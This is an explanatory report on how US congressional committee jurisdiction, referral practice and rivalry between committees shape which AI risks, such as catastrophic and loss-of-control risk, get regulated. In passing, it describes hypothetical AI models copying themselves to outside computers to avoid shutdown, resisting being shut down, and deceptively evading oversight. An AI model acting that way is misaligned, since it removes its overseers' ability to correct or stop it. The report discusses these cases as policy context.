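# How competition among congressional committees shapes which AI risks get regulated

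## How a bill reaches a committee, and which committees deal with AI

Members of the United States Congress write most federal law in committees. Each committee has authority over a list of subjects, and on those subjects its members hear witnesses, rewrite bills and decide which ones to send to the full House or Senate. No list names artificial intelligence, but AI affects many of the listed subjects, such as consumer protection, copyright, elections, exports and defense, so several committees can claim authority over it at once. Congress enacted a law on sexual deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, in May 2025, but by December 2026 it had enacted no law on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), written after the November elections, discusses such a law only as a prospect for 2027. The committee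 system may explain part of this difference, but it may explain rather little, since party control, lobbying and public pressure also affect which bills pass.

Debate about frontier AI focuses largely on two risks. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties or the failure of critical infrastructure. For example, a chatbot might give a small group with no laboratory training working instructions for a nerve agent. Loss-of-control risk is the risk that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can correct or stop it, for example if a model copies itself to outside computers while engineers are trying to shut it down. Loss of control can lead to catastrophic harm, but it does not have to.

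The ENFORCE Act would let the president require an export license for AI systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or mount cyberattacks, and for systems that deceptively evade human oversight. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme AI risks, describes the bill in a May 2026 guide to the committees for congressional staff. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill because it has authority over export controls, though it has no special expertise in AI that escapes its developers. A committee's claim to a bill usually depends much more on what the bill would do about a danger than on the danger itself.

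### From introduction to referral

Any member can introduce a bill, which is then referred to one or more committees. The House and Senate handle referral differently.

House Rule XII requires the Speaker to send a bill, "to the maximum extent feasible," to every committee with jurisdiction over any of its provisions. Jurisdiction is a committee's recognized authority over a subject. It entitles the committee to receive bills on that subject and to report them, which means approving them and sending them to the full chamber. Most jurisdiction comes from clause 1 of House Rule X, which lists the subjects assigned to each standing (permanent) committee. The Speaker formally holds the power to refer bills, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*, the House parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes the daily decisions and will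 hear arguments from members when a bill's wording is ambiguous.

Sponsors can therefore steer a bill toward a particular committee by how they draft it. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral* (2014) notes that, when referring a bill, the Speaker and parliamentarian may also weigh the sponsor's committee assignment and known expertise, especially when the sponsor is a committee's chair or its senior minority-party member (the "ranking member").

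Committee jurisdictions often overlap, and did so before AI. The Congressional Research Service uses roads as an example. The Transportation and Infrastructure Committee handles road construction, Appropriations handles yearly spending on roads, and Ways and Means handles the fuel taxes that help pay for them. Energy and Commerce handles vehicle safety, as a matter of consumer protection.

Suppose, then, that a House bill would make AI developers test their models before release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the tests, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would fine companies that skipped them, and lying about the results would be a crime. That bill would probably get a multiple referral, meaning that more than one committee would receive it. House practice now allows these forms:

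- **Primary referral.** The Speaker names one committee as primary because it has authority over the bill's main subject. Here that would most likely be Energy and Commerce.
- **Additional referral.** Other committees receive the bill at introduction for the provisions in their field. Science could claim the NIST provision and Judiciary the new crime. Each committee gets the whole text but should act only on its own part.
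- **Sequential referral.** A further committee receives the bill after another has reported it, always with a deadline. If Energy and Commerce added an export license during its own work, Foreign Affairs could ask for its turn.

The Speaker may also divide a bill and send each part to a different committee (a split referral), but this seldom happens. Reforms adopted in 1974 gave the Speaker the first formal way to send a bill to more than one committee, starting in January 1975. For the next twenty years, Speakers could refer a bill jointly, with no committee in charge. A 1995 rule ended joint referral and required the Speaker to name a primary committee. Since 2003 the Speaker has been allowed to skip naming one in extraordinary circumstances. In 2020 the Congressional Research Service found only three uses of this exception, all on the Medicare prescription drug benefit.

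Senate practice is simpler. Under Rule XXV, the Senate's counterpart to Rule X, a bill normally goes whole to the one committee whose subject predominates in it. Sending it to two committees usually requires unanimous consent. The rule itself, as printed in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, contains a few exceptions. For instance, the Banking Committee can insist on reviewing any bill on the International Monetary Fund that Foreign Relations has reported. The rule has no such exception for technology, so the imaginary testing bill would most likely go to the Commerce Committee alone, even with its criminal penalty, and the Judiciary Committee would have to negotiate for a role.

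### Where a chair can stop a bill

Once a bill reaches a committee, the chair decides whether the committee acts on it. Usually the committee first holds a hearing, where witnesses testify, and then a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on it. If the vote succeeds, the committee reports the bill. In the House, Rule XI and each committee's own rules govern these meetings, as the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) explains. Neither set of rules obliges a chair to put a particular bill on the agenda, so a chair can block a bill by leaving it off until the two-year Congress ends, when all unfinished bills lapse. The AI bills still pending in December 2026 lapse on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and go through referral again.

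Members can, in principle, override a chair. A majority of the committee can call a meeting without the chair's consent, though some of the chair's party colleagues would have to join them. In the House, 218 members can also sign a discharge petition to force a floor vote on a bill that has sat in committee for 30 legislative days. Few petitions get that far. One that did, in November 2025, led to the law that opened the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, but the Republican majority was then so narrow that the petition needed only a handful of Republican signatures. Getting enough signatures from the majority party will be harder in the next House. *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, puts the incoming Democratic majority at 250 seats or more, so a petition would need at least 33 Democrats even if every Republican signed.

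According to the Congressional Research Service, House members generally defer to a primary or sole committee on whether to report a bill, and Speakers seldom give a primary committee a deadline. Once the primary committee reports, the Speaker usually sets a deadline for any additional committees, and those that miss it automatically lose the bill. The choice of primary committee therefore matters a great deal, because its chair can kill a bill by not acting, whereas the chair of an additional committee can mostly just delay it.

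A committee chair can usually block an ordinary member's bill by not acting on it, but has much less power to stop a bill the Speaker is determined to pass. House party leaders can bring a bill to the floor without a committee report, and the Senate majority leader can place one directly on the calendar of business.

A reported bill still needs floor time. In the House, broadly supported bills can pass quickly under suspension of the rules (Congressional Research Service 2025), which requires two-thirds of those voting. Other bills usually go through the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate. In the Senate, most contested bills need 60 votes to end debate. With 56 senators, a number Hashim thought possible the morning after the election, Democrats would need four Republican votes. The other chamber must then pass the same text, after its own referral and usually its own committee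 stage, and the president must sign it. A frontier AI bill therefore needs at least two committee chairs to let it through, or leaders willing to bypass them.

Hearings are easier to hold than markups because they require less authority. A committee with oversight jurisdiction can investigate a subject even when it has no power to report bills on it, so committees overlap more in oversight than in legislation. In autumn 2026, for example, several committees were looking into the chipmaker Nvidia's compliance with export controls. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that the House Intelligence and Foreign Affairs committees and the House select committee on China scheduled a transcribed interview with the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for December 1, and that the Senate Banking Committee planned a hearing for December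 3. A select committee is one that a chamber creates for a particular purpose, often without the power to report bills, and the China committee lacks that power. A count of hearings therefore shows which members are interested in a problem, but it is poor evidence of who could write the law.

### What the rules give each committee

The House and Senate rules that assign subjects to committees predate AI by decades. Congress consolidated its committees in 1946, and most of House Rule X derives from nineteenth- and twentieth-century precedents, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate's list still assigns the Panama Canal, which the United States handed over in 1999, to two committees. Committees have statutory jurisdiction over the subjects that the rules spell out. They also gain common-law jurisdiction through past referrals, which matters a good deal for a subject that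 the rules leave out.

The tables below list the subjects each committee can use to claim jurisdiction over AI. The agencies and AI matters come mostly from the Future of Life Institute's guide, and some of those matters date from 2024. The guide leaves out the two committees that handle elections. The last column names the Democrat most likely to take over the committee in January 2027.

**House committees**

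| Committee | Subjects in Rule X | Agencies | AI matters handled | Chair, 2026 | Likely chair, 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy and Commerce | Interstate and foreign commerce; consumer protection | FTC; Departments of Commerce and Energy | AI's demand for energy; AI in health care | Brett Guthrie | Frank Pallone |
| Science, Space, and Technology | Scientific research and development; NIST | NIST; National Science Foundation | Reporting of AI incidents; legal basis for a federal AI safety body | Brian Babin | Zoe Lofgren |
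| Judiciary | Civil and criminal proceedings; copyrights | Justice Department | AI and intellectual property | Jim Jordan | Jamie Raskin |
| House Administration | Federal elections | Election Assistance Commission; Federal Election Commission | AI tools in House offices | Bryan Steil | Joe Morelle |
| Foreign Affairs | Export controls; foreign relations | State Department; Bureau of Industry and Security | Export licenses for dangerous AI systems; chip exports | Brian Mast | Gregory Meeks |
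| Armed Services | Common defense; research for the armed services | Defense Department | AI in the annual defense bill, including biotechnology | Mike Rogers | Adam Smith |
| Homeland Security | Homeland security policy | Department of Homeland Security | AI and cybersecurity | Andrew Garbarino | Bennie Thompson |

**Senate committees**

| Committee | Subjects in Rule XXV | Agencies | AI matters handled | Chair, 2026 | Likely chair, 2027 |
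| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Interstate commerce; communications; consumer products and services; technology policy; standards | FTC; NIST; National Science Foundation | Legal basis for the AI Safety Institute | Ted Cruz | Maria Cantwell |
| Judiciary | Civil and criminal proceedings; copyrights; civil liberties | Justice Department | Hearings on AI oversight; a proposal to license advanced AI | Chuck Grassley | Sheldon Whitehouse |
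| Rules and Administration | Federal elections | Election Assistance Commission; Federal Election Commission | Deceptive AI content in campaigns | Mitch McConnell | Alex Padilla |
| Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | Export controls; defense production | Bureau of Industry and Security | Chip exports; trial schemes for AI | Tim Scott | Elizabeth Warren |
| Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Organization of the executive branch; government information | Department of Homeland Security; its cybersecurity agency | Agencies' purchases of AI; safeguards against weapons and cyber threats | Rand Paul | Open |
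| Armed Services | Common defense; military research and development | Defense Department | Human control of nuclear weapons; the military's AI workforce | Roger Wicker | Jack Reed |

The House and Senate divide AI issues among their committees differently. Senate Commerce handles consumer protection, communications, technology policy and standards, while the House splits them between Energy and Commerce and Science. A bill that has NIST write safety tests and the FTC enforce them therefore falls under one committee in the Senate and two in the House. Export controls belong to Foreign Affairs in the House and to Banking in the Senate, so bills on the sale of AI chips to China go to senators who usually work on banks and mortgages.

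Some committees have firmer claims to AI issues than others. The Senate rule explicitly lists export controls, copyrights and federal elections. The Senate homeland security committee's claim rests partly on a 2004 resolution that changed its jurisdiction without amending Rule XXV, which still lists the committee under its old name, Governmental Affairs. Neither chamber's rule has an entry resembling loss of control, so a committee has to claim it under a broader heading, such as interstate commerce, technology policy or the common defense.

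The tables omit some committees. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee oversees the Energy Department's national laboratories, and its members have proposed that the department assess AI risks. The House and Senate intelligence committees can report bills, which is unusual for select committees. The Senate committee used its annual bill for fiscal year 2025 to set up an AI security center inside the National Security Agency.

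### The chairs in January 2027

The names in the last column are forecasts. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, and K&L Gates expected the party to settle most committee posts informally in the ten weeks before then and formalize them when the new Congress met. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures*, each party in the House has a steering committee that nominates members for committee seats, and the full party group then votes. Senate parties weigh seniority most heavily, according to *Democrats Flip the Senate*, by the law firm Jenner & Block. The ranking member therefore usually becomes chair, and most of the forecasts above are based on that custom.

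News reports support a few of them. Jenner & Block expected Raskin to chair House Judiciary and reported that Whitehouse planned to seek the Senate Judiciary post, which Dick Durbin's retirement leaves open. *These Massachusetts Democrats are set to chair powerful congressional committees in 2027* (CBS News, 2026) includes Warren among the prospective chairs. Gary Peters, the ranking Democrat on Senate Homeland Security, is also retiring. That vacancy matters more than most because the committee's chair can issue subpoenas without the ranking member's agreement, while most Senate chairs need either that agreement or a committee vote. Most House chairs can also issue subpoenas on their own.

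Hakeem Jeffries, the Speaker-designate, will formally hold the power to refer bills to committees. Rule X will stay the same unless the House amends it. The House adopts its rules at the start of each Congress, so early January is the easiest time to move a subject from one committee to another.

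## How committees gain control of new problems

Neither chamber's rules mention AI, but a parliamentarian still has to send each AI bill to a committee, usually within a day of its introduction. Much of what political scientists know about these choices comes from David King of Harvard. King (1994), in *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions*, argued that committees win most of their new authority one bill at a time, and King (1997), in *Turf Wars*, developed the argument with interviews and case studies. ("Turf" is what people in Congress call jurisdiction.)

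When a bill falls between two committees' subjects, or outside every committee's list, the parliamentarian's choice becomes a precedent, and the committee that receives the bill can expect to receive later ones on the same subject. King called this authority common-law jurisdiction, after the law that judges build up by deciding cases, and considered it just as binding as the written kind. The House education committee, for example, has long handled bills on juvenile delinquency, although no rule gives it the subject and the Judiciary Committee would seem at least as natural a choice. Earlier scholars had mostly concluded that jurisdictions hardly change, but King thought they had missed the changes by studying the written rules, which are rarely revised.

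Changes to the written rules, such as those of 1974 and 1980, mostly recorded jurisdiction that committees had already gained through bill referrals. For example, consumer protection is now one of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's main grounds for claiming AI bills, but it was added to Rule X only in 1974. The committee, under an earlier name, had been working on food additives and product labels since the late 1950s.

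Old precedents can send bills to unexpected committees. Bills on rural internet access go to the House Agriculture Committee as well as to Energy and Commerce, because in the 1930s Agriculture received the bills that brought electricity to farms. Jonathan Gould gives this example in *Law Within Congress* (2020) and argues that parliamentarians follow precedent even more strictly than judges do. According to the Congressional Research Service, even a House committee that receives a bill by mistake gains jurisdiction over bills of that type unless somebody corrects the error. Some committees employ staff known as "border cops" to watch for bills that should have come to them and to look for new subjects to claim.

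### The weight of the bill

When a bill fits no committee neatly, House parliamentarians use a test they call the weight of the bill, asking which committee's existing subjects are closest to most of what the bill would do. King compares this to a court's weighing of evidence and reports that parliamentarians use the test deliberately, so that a new problem goes to members who already know something about a related one. The test requires judgment, and two reasonable people could weigh the same bill differently.

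The Senate similarly refers a bill according to its predominant subject. This is generally the subject that takes up the most text, according to *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* (Oleszek, 2021). Taxes are an exception in both chambers. A tax provision sends a House bill to the Ways and Means Committee whatever else the bill contains, and a Senate bill that raises revenue goes to the Finance Committee even if the revenue language is short.

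Between 1890 and 1910 the Speaker decided ambiguous cases and used them to reward allies, according to *Statement by Professor David C. King* (2003), which was testimony to a House subcommittee. The House parliamentarian took over from about 1911, after members revolted against Speaker Joseph Cannon. The majority party can still overrule or dismiss a parliamentarian, and Senate majorities replaced theirs several times between 1981 and 2001. Gould, who interviewed nearly two dozen parliamentarians and congressional staff, thinks this vulnerability explains much of their attachment to precedent, because an official who can point to an earlier decision is harder to accuse of taking sides.

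The law a bill would amend is one of the most important factors when a parliamentarian decides which committee should receive the bill. The Congressional Research Service notes that once a committee's bill becomes law, later amendments to that law presumptively go to the same committee. A sponsor who adds a new duty to an existing statute can therefore usually expect the bill to go to the committee responsible for that statute.

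Committees have exploited this presumption. In 1977 Senator Howard Cannon, who chaired the Senate Rules Committee, complained that some committees were amending the bills before them to cover other committees' subjects. If such an amendment became law, the committee that wrote it could claim later bills on the same provision. The Senate responded with a rule that lets any senator object on the floor to a committee amendment containing significant matter outside the committee's jurisdiction. The rule does not cover bills committees write themselves, though Oleszek adds that such a bill would probably stall until the other committees agreed to it.

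King recommended a version of the same tactic in 2003. He told members of the House's temporary select committee on homeland security that if the House would not amend Rule X in their favor, he would be tempted to "aggressively amend" the law that had created the Department of Homeland Security. The amendments would give the committee a stronger claim to later bills on the department, allowing it to "stealthily become the status quo." The House created a permanent committee in 2005, but the Speaker announced that bills sent to the select committee would not count as precedents for it, according to the notes in the *Rules of the House of Representatives*. House leaders can thus cancel a precedent if they anticipate the problem, which makes common-law jurisdiction a little less binding than King's account suggests.

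Earlier referrals count most when the bills were short and covered a single subject, because it is then clear why the committee received them. Expertise also matters, and a committee can build it before any bill exists. The Congressional Research Service observes that when a member introduces a bill soon after taking part in hearings on its subject, there may be an implicit understanding that the bill should go to that member's committee.

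A bill's title and preamble, where the sponsor can state a purpose, may also decide a close referral. Gould finds that parliamentarians rely freely on legislative purpose when they interpret rules and precedents. In the House, the title probably matters most in choosing the primary committee, because other committees can still receive the bill for the provisions in their jurisdiction. In the Senate, a title about consumer safety will do little to change the referral of a bill that mostly creates new crimes.

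Before introducing a bill, congressional staff can show a draft to the parliamentarian's office to learn which committee would likely get it. One House parliamentarian told Gould that the office sometimes asks which committee the sponsor wants and suggests rewording. In the best-known case of drafting for a referral, supporters of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 wrote it to go to the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Judiciary Committee, avoiding committees whose Southern chairs opposed civil rights.

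### King's study of the House Commerce Committee

King examined the House Commerce Committee, now Energy and Commerce, from 1947 to 1990 to find out how much authority a committee can gain through referrals. He collected records of 2,534 hearings and identified 221 topics in them. He sorted the topics into those the House rules assigned to the committee and those it could claim only through precedent.

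When in doubt, he counted a topic as covered by the rules. For instance, he put a 1947 hearing on iodized salt under "public health." But he could find nothing in the rules to justify the committee's work that same year on the bill to create the National Science Foundation.

Over the 44 years, the committee received bills on 133 issues that expanded its jurisdiction, or about three a year. Of these, 110 (83 percent) came up together with a bill on a subject the committee already controlled. In 1956, for example, the committee received a bill on the safe transport of migrant farm workers, who often crossed state lines and so fell under its authority over interstate transportation. A month later, one of its subcommittees was investigating traffic safety in general. When Ralph Nader's campaign made car safety a national issue in the mid-1960s, the committee was ready to act on it.

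King also measured how much of the committee's work rested on precedent alone. He counted the printed pages of hearings on bills referred to the committee, excluding hearings without a bill because they set no precedent. Just after the 1946 reorganization, more than 90 percent of these pages concerned subjects named in the rules. The share that rested on precedent then grew, with large swings from year to year, and peaked at 54 percent in 1971, when the committee held long hearings on air pollution, solid waste, cigarette labels and automobile safety.

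The 54 percent figure describes a single year, and a few long hearings can change a page count considerably. In 1959 the share fell by half because the committee spent that year on stock market regulation and railroad unemployment, which the rules covered. The share also falls whenever the House updates its rules. It dropped from 35 to 15 percent in the two years after the 1980 rule change because the new rules covered energy subjects that the committee had already taken up. The figure also depends on how one interprets the rules, which gave the committee "interstate and foreign commerce generally." A broad reading of that phrase could include car safety, and much of the growth would then disappear.

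Counting hearings on referred bills also leaves out much of the committee's later work, because these made up 83 percent of its hearings before 1975 but only about half in later years. The count shows where a committee spent its time but gives little indication of whether the committee reported a bill or Congress passed one.

King chose to study Commerce because people in Congress considered it the most expansionist committee in the House. He wanted to test the view that jurisdictions stay fixed, and argued that if Commerce had gained nothing through referrals, there was no reason to expect that other committees had. One clear case of growth is enough to refute that view, but it doesn't show how fast an ordinary committee grows, and the figure of three new issues a year is probably near the top of the range.

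King has some evidence from other committees. A House manual of precedents recorded an average of 18 expansions of jurisdiction a year across all committees from 1935 to 1963, and he thinks the true number was higher. So the process was common, even if Commerce was unusually good at it.

Commerce's advantage came largely from the many subjects it already covered. Its jurisdiction grew about as fast in the 1980s under John Dingell, who was famous for taking over other committees' subjects, as it had in the late 1950s and early 1960s under Oren Harris, whom some observers dismissed as unaggressive. King concludes that a chair's ambition matters less than the breadth of the committee's existing subjects, because a committee has to base its claim to a new problem on a related subject it already covers.

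### From steamboats to public health

Because committees use the authority they already hold to gain more, early referrals can affect referrals made much later. Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome of a process depends on the order of its steps. King's main example is how the Commerce Committee came to control public health.

The committee dates from 1795 and at first dealt with trade and shipping. Its work on shipping led to bills on navigation safety, which soon included quarantine rules for seaports. In 1798 Congress, acting through the committee, created the Marine Hospital Service to oversee the quarantine of arriving immigrants.

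The service then expanded inland because of steamboats, whose boilers often exploded. On the western rivers alone, explosions killed 1,155 people between 1848 and 1852. The service placed hospitals along the busiest rivers, where such accidents were likely. When yellow fever and cholera struck later in the century, it was the only federal health organization able to help, and Congress eventually renamed it the Public Health Service. Since the Commerce Committee already handled the service, the committee also received bills on epidemics, and by 1900 it had broad authority over health. The House did not write any of this authority into its rules until 1946.

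The U.S. House Energy and Commerce Committee, which originally dealt with merchant ships, now handles bills on AI in health care. The notes that the House prints with its rules still list marine hospitals, quarantine stations and leprosy among the committee's subjects.

King goes further and says that a single different referral a generation ago could have led to a dramatically different set of jurisdictions today. That is harder to establish, because the steamboat history shows that each step relied on the one before it but not whether health would have gone to another committee if an earlier step had been different. Commerce might have gained it another way, since the Constitution's commerce clause gave the committee a plausible claim to almost anything that crossed a state line.

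### One testing duty, drafted four ways

The same reasoning applies to the imaginary bill on testing AI models before release. Suppose its sponsor drops the mix of agencies and considers four simpler versions that address the same danger and impose the same duty, differing only in the statute and the enforcing agency. The referrals below are predictions based on the rules and precedents, and a parliamentarian with the full text of a bill might decide otherwise.

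| How the bill imposes the duty | Likely House referral | Likely Senate referral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It amends the FTC Act, so that skipping the tests is an unfair business practice | Energy and Commerce | Commerce |
| It amends the federal criminal code, so that releasing an untested model is a crime | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| It amends NIST's founding law, so that developers must pass tests that NIST writes | Science and Energy and Commerce, with either one primary | Commerce |
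| It sets up a program at the Energy Department, whose laboratories test the models | Energy and Commerce and Science, with either one primary | Energy and Natural Resources, or Commerce |

The FTC version is the easiest to place, because it contains little that any committee other than the two commerce committees could claim.

The criminal version of the bill would go to the Judiciary Committee in each chamber. It would also change the policy, because prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt, while the FTC could seek civil penalties on weaker evidence. A sponsor who picks a committee this way also picks a remedy, which may be worse than the alternative.

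In 1958 the House moved authority over the Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, from the Commerce Committee to its new science committee, according to the notes to the House rules. Under the NIST version, the Science Committee would therefore probably get the bill alone if NIST only published voluntary tests. A compulsory test for private companies looks much more like the regulation of commerce, so Energy and Commerce would at least get an additional referral and could well become the primary committee.

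The Energy Department version is the hardest to predict. In the House, Energy and Commerce has jurisdiction over the department's general management, while Science handles energy research. If the nuclear weapons laboratories ran the tests, Armed Services might also ask for a share of the bill. In the Senate, the referral probably depends on what most of the bill covers. It would suit the Energy and Natural Resources Committee if it mainly set up a laboratory program, and Commerce if it mainly set requirements for companies.

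A small addition to a bill can make any of these predictions wrong. If the bill charges developers for testing and the parliamentarian decides the charge is a tax, not a fee, Ways and Means gets a referral in the House and the Senate bill goes to Finance. One parliamentarian King interviewed cited the distinction between fees and taxes as an area where jurisdictions had shifted.

The choice would also affect which committee gets later bills. If Congress enacted the criminal version and a member later proposed extending the same section to developers whose models resist being shut down, that bill would go to Judiciary by default. Judiciary would then have a claim to loss-of-control risk only because an earlier sponsor had preferred prosecutors to the FTC. Two sponsors can also introduce competing versions and get two committees working on the same problem, as happened with database bills in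 the House in 1999.

### Why a problem should not stay unclaimed

King's work challenges the idea that catastrophic risks from AI lack a committee home. A problem has a committee home when a committee has recognized jurisdiction over the main remedy and treats the problem as its own business. If King is right, ambitious committees should be looking for problems that have no home yet.

Committees have good reason to look for new problems, because old ones are hard to take from each other. "Nobody in this institution gives up jurisdiction they believe is rightfully theirs," a House chairman says in the Congressional Research Service's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes*. King found that most fights between committees concern subjects that no committee has yet secured. He quotes James Florio, who chaired a House subcommittee in the 1980s, on how authority over the FTC had led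 his members into antitrust and then into trade. Frontier AI offers similar openings. Even a testing requirement alone could plausibly go to any of several committees, and each could claim it without expanding its jurisdiction much. A chair who saw an advantage in the subject could have a colleague introduce a suitable bill, and its referral to the chair's committee could set a precedent within days.

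This does not settle the matter, partly because King counted a problem only once the Commerce Committee had held a hearing on it. His data therefore omit problems that every committee ignored, and cannot show how much time usually passes before some committee takes up a problem. The Commerce Committee took most of a century to extend its jurisdiction from seaport quarantine to health in general.

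In King's account, legislators seek jurisdiction because it helps them win elections. They may gain little from claiming jurisdiction over a danger that has not yet hurt anyone in their districts, even if it would be easy to claim. A referral gives a committee the authority to act on a bill, but the chair may have no interest in using that authority.

King's theory fits better with the complaint that too many committees control a part of AI. King blames fragmented jurisdiction on committees' attempts to claim pieces of large issues such as the environment and health care. If AI follows this pattern, one committee will control testing standards, another chip exports and another criminal penalties, and each will have precedents for defending its part against any committee that tries to write a single law covering all three.

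## What rivalry between committees does to a bill

When two committees can both claim a new problem, their members have reason to write a bill both to shape the policy and to influence which committee will handle the subject in later years. *Committee Jurisdiction, Congressional Behavior and Policy Outcomes* (John de Figueiredo, working paper 2011; published in *Public Choice*, 2013) models how members trade these goals against each other. It concludes that rivalry generally makes bills more moderate, because a committee that fears a rival will soften its own bill to keep the rival out.

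Rivalry can also stop bills altogether. The evidence for this is somewhat better than the evidence for moderation, though neither is strong.

### The trade-off between policy and jurisdiction

In the model, an incumbent committee normally handles a subject and already has a bill under way. A member of another committee, the challenger, is considering a competing bill. With probability *p*, the parliamentarian sends the competing bill to the challenger's own committee. Otherwise it goes to the incumbent committee, which lets it die.

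A successful challenger gets a policy closer to the one it wants, and it gains jurisdiction over later bills and over the agency or court that carries out the law. De Figueiredo assumes that whatever jurisdiction one committee gains, the other loses. The incumbent therefore has a reason to amend its own bill toward the challenger's position until writing a competing bill is no longer worth the challenger's effort.

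De Figueiredo describes this condition in words and leaves the formal model to an online appendix. A simplified version needs three quantities. *D* is the distance between the policies the two committees want, *J* is what the jurisdiction is worth to the challenger in the same units, and *c* is the cost of drafting and promoting a bill. A challenge gives the challenger a probability *p* of gaining both *D* and *J*, at a cost of *c*. The smallest concession that keeps the challenger out is therefore:

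concession = *p* × (*D* + *J*) − *c*

If the result is negative, the incumbent needs to concede nothing.

Suppose the House Judiciary Committee wants a maximum fine of $70 million for AI developers that skip safety tests, and Energy and Commerce wants $10 million, so *D* is $60 million. Suppose also that members of Energy and Commerce value jurisdiction over AI testing as much as a $40 million change in the fine, and dislike the work of writing a bill as much as a $10 million change in the wrong direction. These invented figures show how much depends on *p*.

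| Chance that the rival's bill goes to the rival's committee | Concession needed | Fine in Judiciary's bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9% | None | $70 million |
| 30% | $20 million | $50 million |
| 50% | $40 million | $30 million |
| 70% | $60 million | $10 million |

Conceding makes sense for Judiciary as long as it values the jurisdiction as highly as its rival does. It would lose *p* × (*D* + *J*) on average from a challenge, and *c* less than that by conceding.

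When *p* is above 70 percent, no concession is large enough to prevent a competing bill. The same is true at lower probabilities if the rival cares a great deal about jurisdiction. If Energy and Commerce valued jurisdiction at $200 million, Judiciary would have to concede $68 million even when *p* is 30 percent, which is more than the entire policy gap between them. Judiciary could adopt its rival's policy outright and still face a competing bill. Moderation therefore depends on the committees caring about policy as well as jurisdiction. De Figueiredo predicts that members who value jurisdiction highly enough will introduce bills they do not especially like to get it.

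The incumbent committee moves toward its rival's position, which makes the bill more moderate only if the rival is on the other side of the middle. If Energy and Commerce had wanted a fine of $200 million, the same rivalry would have led Judiciary to raise its figure.

Under multiple referral, the incumbent keeps part of its jurisdiction whatever happens, so De Figueiredo expects it to concede less, but still something. A Speaker who dislikes the likely compromise could also lower *p* by sending the competing bill straight to the incumbent. He thinks this is uncommon, since Speakers leave referrals to the parliamentarian and often cannot foresee what a committee will concede.

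### The database bills of 1999

De Figueiredo tested the model on a fight over copying from online databases. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* that copyright does not protect facts, although it can protect an original selection or arrangement of them. The internet then made it easy to copy facts in bulk. Bidder's Edge, a company that let shoppers compare online auctions, was copying about 80,000 pages a day from eBay.

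In January 1999 Howard Coble, who chaired the House Judiciary subcommittee on intellectual property, introduced a bill to stop such copying. eBay, real estate agents and the publisher Reed Elsevier supported it. The Congressional Record (1999) lists the bill as H.R. 354, an amendment to the copyright title of the U.S. Code. De Figueiredo mistakenly calls it H.R. 353, which the Record lists as a Medicare bill for people with the nerve disease ALS, and wrongly describes it as an amendment to the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law. The text that Judiciary later reported, the House of Representatives' *Collections of Information Antipiracy Act* (1999), leaves antitrust law unchanged.

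The mistake does little to weaken his argument, because Judiciary handles both copyright and antitrust. A lobbyist who helped write the bill told de Figueiredo that its drafters chose which law to amend so that the bill would go to Judiciary.

Yahoo, Bloomberg, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and more than a hundred universities opposed Coble's bill. The American Library Association objected that the bill would protect facts for the first time, according to College & Research Libraries News. The opponents persuaded Thomas Bliley, who chaired the House Commerce Committee, to introduce a competing bill, H.R. 1858, on May 19. Bliley's bill gave enforcement to the FTC, which his committee oversees, and the parliamentarian referred the bill to his committee.

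*Noncreative Database Bills in the House* (Jeweler, 1999) explains that the two bills differed sharply in strength. Under Coble's bill, database owners could sue for up to three times their losses, and people who deliberately copied for profit risked five years in prison. Bliley's bill allowed neither private lawsuits over copied databases nor prison terms. It also applied only to databases created after it became law, while Coble's covered existing ones.

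Judiciary approved Coble's bill on May 26, a week after Bliley introduced his, and Commerce approved Bliley's on August 5. The House of Representatives' *House Report 106-1047*, which covers the Commerce Committee's work during that Congress, records that both committees formally reported their bills on September 30. The Speaker then sent each bill to the rival committee with a deadline of October 8. Neither committee reported the other's bill by the deadline, so both lost their claim. The House never voted on either bill. The last recorded step for Bliley's, according to Congress' *Consumer and Investor Access to Information Act of 1999* (1999), was its placement on the calendar of bills ready for floor debate.

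Supporters kept trying. The eWeek article *Putting a stop to database piracy* describes a subcommittee hearing on a narrower draft, held about seven years after the first attempts.

### How well the case supports the model

The model can explain why Coble wrote such a strong bill if Judiciary saw little danger of a challenge. De Figueiredo estimates that danger at about 9 percent. Judiciary had held 86 percent of the House's legislative hearings on copyright from 1946 to 1994, which left 14 percent for other committees. He then subtracts 5 points for the Science Committee, whose chair was in line to lead Judiciary and did not want to spoil his chances. (The paper's table gives slightly different shares, which would put the estimate nearer 7 percent.)

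But the hearing record mostly reflects how often other committees took up copyright at all, so it is not really an estimate of *p*, the chance that the parliamentarian will send a competing bill to the challenger's committee once somebody has introduced it. Because Bliley had written his bill around the FTC, the weight-of-the-bill test made its referral to Commerce close to certain. With *p* that high, the model predicts either a large concession from Judiciary or a fight that no concession could prevent. Judiciary made no concession, which fits the model's account of deterrence only if Coble's side did not foresee the challenge.

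De Figueiredo's interviews with 15 lobbyists from both sides suggest that the drafters of Coble's bill did not expect a rival bill. One lobbyist who had helped write it recalled discussing the possibility with Coble's staff and dismissing it. Asked whether they would have proposed lower penalties if they had expected a rival, the lobbyist said "possibly," but added that they had never really discussed it. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the threat of a rival moderates a bill, and it is one person's guess.

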